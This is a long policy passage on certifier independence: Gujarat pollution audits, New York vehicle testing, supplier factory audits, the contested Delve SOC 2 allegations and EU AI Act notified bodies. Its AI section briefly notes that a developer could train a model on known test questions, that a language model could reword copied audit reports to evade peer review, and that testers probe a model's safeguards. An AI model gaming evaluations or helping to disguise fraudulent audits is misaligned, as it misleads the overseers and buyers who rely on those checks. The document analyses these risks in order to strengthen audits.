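- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only: the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

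To score an auditor's accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided by the standard deviation of the back-checks, which put all pollutants on one scale. They then averaged the results, which tends to cancel out an honest auditor's random errors but not a habit of reporting too little pollution.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

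The table compares the two systems across all pollutants, using the researchers' regression estimates from the end of the second year.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap (false passes) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore removed about four fifths of false passes, but some misreporting continued. For suspended particles, auditors in the reformed system reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, while back-checks found 14%.

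Most of the dishonesty came from the terms of the job, so the reform did more than attract more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it.

Plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at those in the ordinary system, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. Several very dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of this difference. Capping their most extreme readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

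The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties fit this pattern, since plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

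Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. The estimate depends mostly on strong assumptions about how much harm pollution does.

### Which part did the work

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. Testing the parts separately would have needed a much larger sample. The parts also depend on one another. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks their work, they can take the money and still invent readings. If someone checks their work but plants still choose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency can still win clients. In the honesty condition, back-checks raise the probability of detection, and assigning auditors to plants removes the future business a client can offer.

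Auditors in the reformed system reported more pollution than other auditors from the start, before accuracy pay began, so the first three parts of the reform had an effect without it. Their reported readings then fell gradually during the first year, presumably because plants were getting cleaner. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the readings rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those in the ordinary system.

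That jump suggests that paying auditors for accuracy made them more truthful, but the evidence is weaker than the main result because all the auditors in the reformed system switched to accuracy pay at the same time. At the start of the second year, the researchers also reassigned auditors to plants and showed them how their earlier readings had scored. Part of the jump could have come from plants getting new auditors, or from auditors learning that their readings were being scored.

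### New York's fixed price and free choice

Vehicle emissions testing in New York State had weaker versions of two of Gujarat's reforms. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. In 2010 it also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of testing stations and revoked 66 licences. But drivers still chose and paid the station. This is the usual arrangement in the United States. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* counts 27 states that license many private testing firms and 11 that run their own stations.

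Because prices are fixed, a station can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing their cars. The test brings in little money compared with repairs. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, cite an estimate of more than $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. They found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Stations with more competitors nearby were also more likely to lose the customers they failed.

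The researchers analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They measured each station's competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles of it, about two city blocks. The average station had 1.6 competitors within that distance.

Each additional nearby competitor raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after the researchers accounted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the station's area. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor eliminated roughly one failure in 80. The first competitor had about three times the average effect. The researchers estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

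Nobody assigned competitors to stations at random, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively show causation. Still, the pattern is hard to explain without leniency:

- Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when they had more neighbors.
- New stations, which had to win customers from established ones, responded to competition about four times as strongly.
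- Competition made no detectable difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

The most useful comparison for other certification markets is between older cars and newer ones, which faced a stricter test. An inspector connects a device to the car's computer and reads any stored faults. A mechanic can erase the faults beforehand, but the computer then marks some of its self-checks as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could take the test with up to two incomplete self-checks, and newer cars with only one. Each additional competing station raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Drivers of newer cars could shop around just as freely, but the stricter limit gave stations less room to help them.

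A test that is hard to manipulate can therefore make up for some of a certifier's lack of independence, but only if the inspector carries it out. Automotive Fleet (2011) reported the arrest of four New York City inspectors accused of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for vehicles they had not tested.

### Auditors in supplier factories

An auditor who walks through a factory has more discretion than one who reads a car's computer. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied how auditors use that discretion when they check working conditions at factories that supply large brands. They used one auditing company's data on 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared different audits of the same factory to estimate how the audit team and the payer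 affected that number.

Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. They recorded 4% fewer when their team included someone who had audited the factory before. These effects are much smaller than the change in Gujarat, perhaps because the factories had less control over their audits. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay.

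A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses in auditing skills recorded about one more violation per audit, but graduate degrees made no detectable difference. More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. All-female teams recorded about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more.

The study has no equivalent of a back-check, so its data can't show whether a team that records more violations is more accurate or just stricter. Training probably does more than raise the number of recorded violations, because Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found in a second paper that working conditions improved more at factories with highly trained auditors.

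Gujarat's ordinary system already made audit firms leave a plant after three years, and they still misreported. Rotating auditors between factories, as Short and colleagues recommend, doesn't remove an auditor's reason to be lenient if the factory still chooses the replacement.

### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and a second team could cheaply repeat the measurement within days. Only some requirements for AI systems are nearly as specific and easy to recheck.

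| Possible requirement | How a second auditor could check the first | Similarity to an emissions limit |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software misses at most 10% of tumours | Run the same version on other scans with known outcomes | High |
| A chatbot tells users that it is not human | Start conversations from ordinary accounts | High |
| Hiring software selects men and women at similar rates | Recalculate the rates from the original records | High, if the records are complete |
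| A model refuses to help with cyberattacks | Try to get around its safeguards | Partial, because the result depends on the tester's skill and effort |
| A company assesses the risks of its systems adequately | Read the same documents and repeat the interviews | Low, because two honest auditors may disagree |

Even the most similar requirements would need many back-checks. Suppose the diagnostic software misses 10% of tumours, and two honest auditors each test it on a different set of 200 scans that show tumours. The difference between their results would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points by chance alone, so a single gap of that size wouldn't show that an auditor was dishonest. If 20 of the first auditor's clients were back-checked this way, the standard deviation of its average gap would fall to about 0.7 points, and a habit of understating the miss rate by 3 points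 would stand out.

This works best for products with many competing vendors, such as medical or hiring software. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced general-purpose models, so Gujarat offers limited lessons for proposals to assign and fund AI auditors centrally. Assignment would still prevent companies from choosing their auditors, but the same few auditors would keep auditing the same few companies, and it would take years to collect enough back-checks to judge any auditor.

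AI systems also change faster than factories. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as developers change a model or the software around it. If a back-check ten days later gave a different result, the first auditor could blame an update. The developer would have to preserve the exact version that the auditor tested, and someone would have to confirm that customers were using that version. A similar problem in vehicle testing is clean scanning, in which an inspector connects the test device to a clean car of the same make and model instead of the customer's.

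A fixed test is also easier to cheat on in AI than in pollution control. To pass, a plant has to emit less sulfur dioxide, at least on the day of the visit, even if it knows the limit in advance. But a developer that has seen the test questions can train its model on the answers without making it better at other questions. A back-check of a model would therefore need new questions of similar difficulty, which cost more to produce than a second air sample.

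Back-checks catch auditors who misreport what they could have measured, but they are less useful when the client deceives the auditor, because the client may deceive the second auditor in the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. According to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible.

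For requirements that depend on judgment, such as adequate risk assessment, the factory audits are a closer precedent than Gujarat. A scheme owner could send a second audit team to some clients without sharing the first team's findings. Large disagreements would show that the certificate depends on who does the audit. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because both teams might be equally lenient.

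For more honest AI audits to make a difference, someone would also have to act on them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down, while those slightly over the limit changed little. A company that does poorly in a voluntary AI audit may lose only its certificate, and it has little reason to improve if its customers don't ask for one.

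## Security reports sold with compliance software: SOC 2 and Delve

Banks, hospital groups and other large American buyers often ask a software vendor for a SOC 2 report before signing a contract. In the report, a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls over customers' data, such as who can open files and how staff respond to a break-in. The vendor chooses and pays the accounting firm, and often finds it through a company that sells compliance software. In March 2026 an anonymous author, DeepDelver, accused one such company, Delve, of writing the auditors' conclusions itself (*Delve*, 2026). Delve denies this.

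### Who should write each part

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these reports, and only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue one. A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accounting firm KPMG says some organizations use SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a supplier.

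A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. The auditor gives an opinion and lists any exceptions (controls that failed a test), so neither report is strictly a certificate. A hospital could not learn from either report, or from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, how accurate a vendor's diagnostic software is.

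The client and the auditor write different parts:

| Part | Contents | Proper author |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Auditor's report | Scope of the work and overall opinion | Auditor |
| 2. Management's assertion | Signed promise that the client's statements are accurate | Client, usually from an auditor's template |
| 3. System description | The client's products, systems and security measures | Client |
| 4. Controls, tests and results | Each control, how the auditor tested it and what the test found | Client lists the controls, often with an adviser; auditor writes the tests and results |
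| 5. Other information | Anything the client wants to add, such as why a control failed | Client |

If someone else writes the tests and results in part 4 and the auditor only signs them, the buyer is relying on an examination that may not have happened.

### Software vendors as brokers

Preparing for a SOC 2 audit used to mean collecting dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets by hand. Compliance software can connect to a client's systems and gather much of this evidence automatically. Dozens of vendors now sell it, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy. Auditors quoted in the article accept that the software saves work, but they object to marketing that promises results in weeks or even hours, which pressures auditors to cut corners.

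Most of these vendors are not CPA firms, so they cannot issue the report. Some have therefore built networks of accounting firms to send clients to, often small and sometimes with overseas operations. One company may then supply the client's policies, store its evidence and introduce it to its auditor. ISO certifiers are banned from combining advice with certification, but that ban would not by itself stop this arrangement, because the adviser and the auditor are separate companies.

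*SOC engagements*, an ethics article in the *Journal of Accountancy*, lists contract terms that can threaten an auditor's independence, including exclusive relationships, fixed deadlines and packages in which the software vendor sets the audit fee. Some contracts require the auditor to pay the vendor for access to evidence. Under the AICPA's code of conduct, the auditor must set the fee and decline the work if no safeguard can adequately protect its independence.

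The simplified model of capture shows why concentrated referrals matter. An auditor with 100 equally profitable clients earns 1% of its profit from each. If a false report has a 5% chance of being detected, the auditor does better to report a client's failures honestly, even if it loses that client. But if 60 of the clients came through one software vendor, and the vendor would send them all elsewhere after an unfavorable report, the auditor does better to report honestly only if the chance of detection is above 60%. Those 60 clients then affect the auditor's incentives as one very large client would, although each still signs its own contract with the auditor.

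### The leaked drafts

Two dropouts from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Delve in 2023. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in The Tech, the university's student newspaper. Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers, including several AI startups. Its main selling point was speed, which the company attributed to AI.

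DeepDelver worked for one of those customers and investigated with people from others. In December 2025, a few hundred customers had been told by email that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their confidential reports was open to the public. DeepDelver reprints Delve's reply to customers, in which the company blamed human error and described the linked files as draft audit reports.

The leaked set that DeepDelver analyzed had 575 files. Of these, 81 were forms for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, and the other 494 were SOC 2 reports, including 259 of Type II. DeepDelver searched them for particular passages:

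| Passage | Reports containing it |
|---|---|
| Description of software that scans the client's devices | 493 of 494 |
| An ungrammatical sentence about security policies | 492 of 494 |
| Finding that the response to security incidents could not be tested because there had been none | 259 of 259 Type II |
| Finding that communication of major staff changes could not be tested because there had been none | 259 of 259 Type II |
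| Finding that deletion of departing customers' data could not be tested because no customer had left | 259 of 259 Type II |
| A finding about security incidents entered under the control for cybersecurity insurance | 259 of 259 Type II |

In every Type II report, the first finding in the table was missing the same word. The one report without the device-scanning passage had its own, more detailed system description, but according to DeepDelver its controls and auditor's conclusions were the same as those in the other reports.

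Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the client supplied a signature or a description of its business. DeepDelver also found that meaningless strings of letters in the spreadsheet reappeared in the corresponding reports, which suggests that a script had filled in a template. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes a further allegation that conclusions existed before the observation periods ended.

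DeepDelver also alleges that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and relied on audit firms that signed whatever it sent them.

### Delve's account

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or fabricates evidence. It describes Delve's product as software that organizes a client's information and helps the client meet the requirements. Auditors can review the evidence on a dashboard, and the client receives a draft report to edit. The response says that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report, for which they alone are responsible.

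Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve says the network consists of established, accredited firms that other compliance platforms also use. It attributes the similar wording to standard sets of controls and to templates that the auditors provide. It says the pre-filled minutes and policies are starting points that customers must review and correct.

In April 2026 Delve's founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower." They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. The Tech reported that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had by then removed Delve from its directory, and that one founder described this as parting ways. The split does not show that the allegations are true.

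In a separate statement, Delve offered customers a free new audit by an independent firm that had undergone peer review, and a free penetration test, in which a specialist tries to break into a system. It also promised to label templates more clearly and to let customers see its communications with their auditors. These remedies are useful whichever account is right, since a second auditor could find problems the first one missed.

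### What identical text can prove

The allegations remain contested, and the shared text supports some of them better than others. The 493 matching reports show that Delve's clients used a common template for their system descriptions. Delve's explanation accounts for this, since companies that rent similar cloud services and adopt the same controls will describe them in similar words. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, reports as a finding that 493 reports were nearly identical, but a search for one passage can't establish that. The number of reports may also exceed the number of companies, because some of the spreadsheet's entries were tests or duplicates.

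The test results are much harder to explain as standard wording, because they describe events at each company. If a young software company has a 90% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, the chance that 259 such companies all lose none is 0.9^259, or about one in 700 billion. Even at 99% per company, the chance is only about 7%. All 259 would also have to have had no security incidents and no major staff changes. At 99% for each of the three, and assuming independence, the chance is about one in 2,500. Almost certainly, nobody had checked all these facts before they went into the drafts.

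But they were drafts, and Delve says clients get a draft before the auditor tests the controls, so the results in it could be placeholders for the auditor to replace. The dispute is therefore about whether auditors replaced them. DeepDelver says they did not, and shows two clients whose final reports differed from the drafts only in the auditor's signature. If that held for all 259, auditors would have signed some false results. DeepDelver claims that every other final report also matched its draft, but two examples can't establish that, and it has so far given no other evidence.

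DeepDelver's own evidence shows that using Delve did not prevent an auditor from doing its own work. Another audit firm had examined a well-known Delve customer, and the firm's tests and conclusions were specific to that customer, although the system description followed the template.

Matching text also cannot show who wrote the template, whether an auditor looked at evidence before signing, or whether any client's data was at risk. The auditors' working papers, which record what they inspected and when, would be much better evidence. Outsiders do not normally see them, but peer reviewers do.

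### Peer review and its gaps

Accounting firms that perform these examinations and belong to the AICPA's peer review program must be reviewed every three years. The reviewer is usually from another accounting firm, which the firm under review normally chooses and pays. This creates the same basic conflict of interest as when a company chooses and pays the firm that examines it. According to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), a reviewer studies the firm's quality controls and examines working papers from a sample of its engagements, which must include SOC 2 work if the firm does any.

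A new firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrolls in the program, or after it should have enrolled. A firm that signs 1,000 reports a year could issue 1,500 before that review is due. Later reviews cover one year in three, and a pass applies to the firm's system as a whole. The AICPA states that peer review gives no assurance about any individual engagement, so a buyer can't treat a pass as confirmation of the report it received.

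Copied work is hard to spot in a single file, because a template can look reasonable on its own. The AICPA addressed this in a May 2026 alert to peer reviewers, described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers should look at how a firm uses compliance software and whether its deadlines are realistic. If they see signs of elevated risk, they may select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with earlier reports.

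Under the guidance, engagements do not meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because nobody adapted the work to each client. The firm may then have to revise its quality controls or let an outsider review completed engagements. AICPA staff planned to start contacting the leaders of relevant peer reviews on 1 June.

Comparing five engagements is an improvement, but it works best against firms that copy almost everything. If a firm has copied half of its reports from a template, a reviewer who picks five at random has an 81% chance of getting at least two copies, the minimum needed to notice the repetition. If the firm has copied only a fifth of them, the chance falls to 26%. A firm could also defeat the comparison by having a language model reword each report, so reviewers still need to check whether the working papers contain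 real evidence.

Peer review covers the accounting firm but not the software vendor that sends it clients. The AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) guidance on these business arrangements is also for AICPA members. An auditor following it might refuse a bad contract, but the vendor can offer the same contract to another firm. State boards of accountancy license CPAs and can act on complaints, but someone first has to notice a problem and report it.

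### Price, speed and unread reports

A buyer often asks only whether a vendor has a SOC 2 report. DeepDelver says that quite a few large customers of the company where the author worked never opened its report. They "just tick some internal box and move on." Chio argues that buyers should have asked whether the vendor does what it claims instead of whether a report exists. That is the right question, though Chio has a commercial interest in it because he runs a company that sells software for assessing vendors.

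A vendor gains little by paying for a thorough report if customers do not read it. DeepDelver's company negotiated Delve's price down from $15,000 to $6,000 by mentioning a competitor, and Delve added ISO/IEC 27001 and a penetration test. DeepDelver later contacted a certifier directly and says the certifier offered both audits for less than $2,000. These figures come from one author, but they fit what auditors told the Journal of Accountancy about intense pressure on fees. Gujarat's plants also paid less for an audit than a proper one cost.

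The client also saves its own time. DeepDelver estimates that preparing for the audit through Delve took about four hours plus two for each employee, compared with more than 200 hours when the company later did the work properly. For a company with ten employees, that is about 24 hours instead of more than 200, which saves about $17,600 if an hour costs $100.

Suppose this company has 20 potential customers, each worth $10,000 in profit. The quick route costs it money only if at least two of them read the report, find it inadequate and refuse to buy. A few careful buyers can therefore make thorough work worthwhile, if the vendor expects to meet them. DeepDelver's company, which did not expect such buyers, knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. It then lost several sales when stricter customers asked for evidence.

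Even a careful buyer may not recognize a copied report if it sees only one. Before DeepDelver's post appeared, a director at Schellman, the audit firm that certified AWS and Anthropic, described the problem in the Journal of Accountancy: "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same." Schellman competes with cheaper firms, but a bank that holds reports from hundreds of vendors can easily make the comparison itself. Most outsiders can't, because SOC 2 reports are restricted documents. DeepDelver could compare them only because of a leak.

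## Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU. For most of these systems, the provider (the company that sells it under its own name) will do the assessment itself. Only biometric systems and AI in certain regulated products may need a notified body to do it. The provider will usually choose and pay that body, as makers of medical devices already do.

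None of these assessments is compulsory yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The first of these rules now apply from December 2027.

### Which systems need a notified body

AI counts as high-risk in two situations. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law requires a third party to assess. Lifts and many medical devices are examples. Or its purpose may fall within one of eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, education, employment and critical infrastructure. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment:

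| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition that picks people out of a crowd, built fully to harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, whichever the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same face recognition without such standards | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Tumour-detection software that already needs a notified body as a medical device | The notified body that assesses the device | 2 August 2028 |

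The provider of the hiring tool follows a procedure called internal control. It checks its own quality-management system and technical documentation against the Act, then declares that the tool conforms. The provider needs no outside approval, even if no standard exists for such tools. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that internal control also has no equivalent of the periodic audits that a notified body carries out after certification. Authorities can still investigate the provider later, but only after someone suspects a problem.

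A provider can also decide that its tool is not high-risk, for instance because the tool performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgment and register the tool, naming the exemption it relies on. Since the amendment, it no longer has to file a summary of its reasons.

Whether a provider of face recognition must use a notified body depends on harmonised standards. Providers that follow these European standards are presumed to meet the law, once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standards. A provider must use a notified body if no such standards exist and the Commission has issued no substitute, or if it has applied only part of a standard. A provider that has applied the standards in full may choose internal control instead. The provider itself judges whether it has done so, and no notified body reviews that judgment before the system goes on sale.

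A separate rule applies to face recognition systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. If such a system needs a notified body, a public authority takes on that role, so the provider cannot choose its certifier.

The tumour-detection software follows the procedure in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), but the notified body must also check it against the AI Act's requirements. A hospital could learn more from this assessment than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under the Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the notified body can obtain the training and test data where relevant and ask the provider for more tests. If those tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters.

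This route exists only while the MDR requires third-party assessment. If the proposed revision of the MDR moved the software into a class that needs no notified body, the software would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act, and would be exempt from the Act's technical requirements as well as the assessment. Jacobs and colleagues found that most custom-made devices are already exempt in this way, including some in the MDR's highest risk class.

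Providers can also avoid assessment by selling early. If a single unit of a system lawfully reaches the EU market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling the same type and model without certification as long as its design does not change significantly. Many AI systems change often, so the exemption may not last long for them, but it still gives a provider of face recognition a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

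### Safeguards against shopping and capture

The Act contains several rules that limit certificate shopping or certifier capture:

| Safeguard | What it requires | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Independence (Article 31) | The notified body has no stake in the provider or its competitors and does no consultancy that could compromise its judgment | Capture |
| Competence (Article 31) | It has permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI and data | Capture, because an examiner who doesn't understand a system has to rely on the client's account |
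| Subcontracting (Article 33) | Subcontractors meet the same requirements, and the notified body takes full responsibility for their work | Capture through a less independent subcontractor |
| Time limits (Article 44) | Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products | Capture, because a lenient pass expires |
| Shared results (Article 45) | The notified body reports refusals and withdrawn certificates to its national authority and to other notified bodies | Shopping |
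| Declaration (Annex VII) | The provider states in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body | Shopping |

Article 31 covers a certifier's side business but not its dependence on certification fees. It does not limit the share of income that can come from one provider. It also does not mention fees that depend on the outcome of the assessment, like the one a Czech notified body reportedly offered for the fictitious hip implant. Such a fee would probably breach the general duty of impartiality, but an explicit ban would be easier to enforce.

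The AI Act's subcontracting rule would have made RINA formally responsible for its local partner's inspection in Karachi. The rule also requires a notified body to get the provider's consent before using a subcontractor. This protects trade secrets, but it lets the provider object to a tester known for strictness.

When a certificate expires, the provider must be assessed again, but it can also move to another notified body. Between assessments, the notified body must carry out periodic audits. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits and does not require any to be unannounced, so the audit rules are weaker for face recognition than for medical devices.

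Article 45 is the strongest measure against shopping in any of the paid certification systems described so far, because the second certifier learns of the first one's refusal without relying on the client. But the duty covers only decisions, so a provider that expects a refusal could avoid a report by withdrawing its application first. The MDR makes manufacturers disclose withdrawn applications, but the AI Act has no such rule of its own. A national authority can ask a notified body about all its assessments, but it would need a reason to do so.

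The Annex VII declaration stops a provider from sending one application to several notified bodies at once and keeping the best result. It does not prevent a provider from revising its documents after a refusal and submitting what is arguably a different application to another body. This is often desirable, since the revision may have fixed the problem.

Public registration makes failures easier to trace. A provider of an Annex III system must enter the notified body's name, the certificate's number and expiry date, and a copy of the certificate in an EU database. If a face-recognition system later turns out to misidentify people, outsiders may be able to see which notified body certified it. This raises the probability of detection in the honesty condition.

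As with medical devices, a provider may choose any notified body in the EU, so it can look for one in a lenient country. If the body has an accreditation certificate, the Commission and other member states have two weeks to object to its designation. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), their experts take part in a joint assessment before designation. The Commission can later suspend or withdraw a designation if the national authority fails to act, but the body may have issued many certificates by then.

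### When the Commission chooses the certifier

Despite these safeguards, the provider normally still chooses and pays its certifier. The 2026 amendment created one exception, under which providers of some high-risk AI systems that need third-party assessment apply to the European Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. The exception covers systems that the Commission's AI Office now supervises, which are those a company builds on its own general-purpose model (a model usable for many different tasks) and those integrated into very large online platforms and search engines.

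The provider pays the notified body directly but cannot dismiss it for being strict. This arrangement resembles the assignment of auditors in Gujarat, but the regulation doesn't require random assignment, fixed fees or repeat tests by someone else. The Commission can end the arrangement at once if a notified body does its work badly.

The exception will probably cover few systems, because it excludes most AI in regulated products and biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that can need a notified body. But it shows that EU lawmakers accept the principle of separating payment for certification from the choice of certifier.

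### Capacity in late 2026

Member states had until August 2025 to appoint a notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries that had appointed both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Twelve had made partial progress, and six had appointed neither. Germany's upper house cleared the country's implementing law in July, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), a press release from the testing association TÜV-Verband. The association asked for designation procedures to follow quickly.

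Two large certifiers have prepared to assess biometric systems under the Act. DEKRA says it was the first to obtain accreditation for this work, from the Dutch accreditation council. Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* described DEKRA as officially authorized to assess systems for remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorization, which sorts people by physical or behavioral traits. BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the Dutch council on 24 March.

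That description goes too far, because accreditation only shows that a certifier is competent. A certifier cannot act as a notified body until a member state has designated it and the period for objections has passed. The Dutch council accredited both companies, but in June the Netherlands had only draft legislation on which authorities would make designations. It is unclear how many bodies member states had designated under the Act by late 2026.

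Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported in October that BSI had launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management before compulsory assessments started. Such early schemes give certifiers practice, but they could also create a commercial relationship with a provider before the official assessment. Article 31 bans consultancy, but it does not clearly prevent a notified body from selling a client other assessments.

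Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, had warned the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the Act and delay new products. Team-NB was also worried about the cost of specialist staff, and asked officials to use existing designation procedures and consider compensating its members. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* attributed delays to countries that had not yet appointed the authorities responsible.

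The 2026 amendment met much of the first request but did not provide compensation. A certifier can submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, if that product law allows it. Notified bodies already designated under a product law such as the MDR can meanwhile assess AI in the products they cover, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31. They must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

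A notified body that applies on the last day may not be designated in time. It has about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect, and designation under the MDR often took much longer. The amended article does not cover what happens to a notified body whose application is still pending. Under a recital, which explains the law but is not binding, the temporary power should last 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire before anyone was obliged to use it.

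Standards are also arriving slowly. The European quality-management standard that CEPA reported in July 2026 gives providers and notified bodies a common description of the system that Article 17 requires. If every notified body audits against it, providers have less to gain from seeking a lenient one. But a face-recognition provider can't avoid a notified body by following this standard alone, because Article 17 is not one of the technical requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, whose standards allow that option.

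### How much third-party assessment the Act needs

In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that AI-specific notified bodies might hardly ever be needed. Under the final law, this is largely true for systems that are not part of a regulated product. Providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas use internal control, and those in the eighth can switch to it once standards are complete. The amended Act lists only three categories of Annex III system for which a certifier can seek designation, all of them biometric.

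Their prediction fits regulated products less well. Where product law requires a notified body, one will assess the AI in medical devices and lifts whether or not harmonised standards for AI exist. Most of this work will go to certifiers that already assess such products, but they will need a designation under the AI Act to continue.

A temporary market for biometric certificates would also weaken certifiers' reasons to be honest. In the earlier example, a certifier that expected its business to last indefinitely could resist dishonest gains of up to 45. If it expects new standards to end the business after three more years, that limit falls to about 12. DEKRA and BSI have more to lose than the certifier in the example because they have other business to protect, but RINA's survival after Karachi shows that a failure in one line of business may do little damage to the rest.

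Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, take a more favorable view of the existing system. They compared the assessment procedures in the product laws the AI Act refers to, and concluded that the standards used to accredit certifiers for these procedures are generally well suited to AI. Their main criticism was that some procedures let a notified body examine a product's design without auditing the company behind it, even though a single inspection reveals little about how a system will behave as it learns or as its provider changes it.

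The Commission had proposed to add that audit, but its draft also removed the notified body's powers to test the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would close one gap and open another. The final amendment resolves that objection by requiring the audit and keeping the testing powers. They also objected that a product escapes the high-risk rules if its own law requires no third-party assessment, however much risk the AI adds, and the amendment does not change this. The European Union also moved machinery out of the Act's direct assessment rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028, and whether the move simplifies the rules or reduces protection will depend on how good those requirements are.

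The accreditation specialists' conclusion is mainly about competence. They note that other scholars object to private certifiers having contracts with the providers they judge, but they do not test that objection in their comparison. A certifier that meets every accreditation standard can still depend on a large client.

Others want third-party assessment for every high-risk system. TÜV-Verband has made the related demand that independent bodies test powerful AI models before launch. Its members would probably sell such tests, but the case against self-assessment is still strong where victims cannot detect a failure, as with hiring software.

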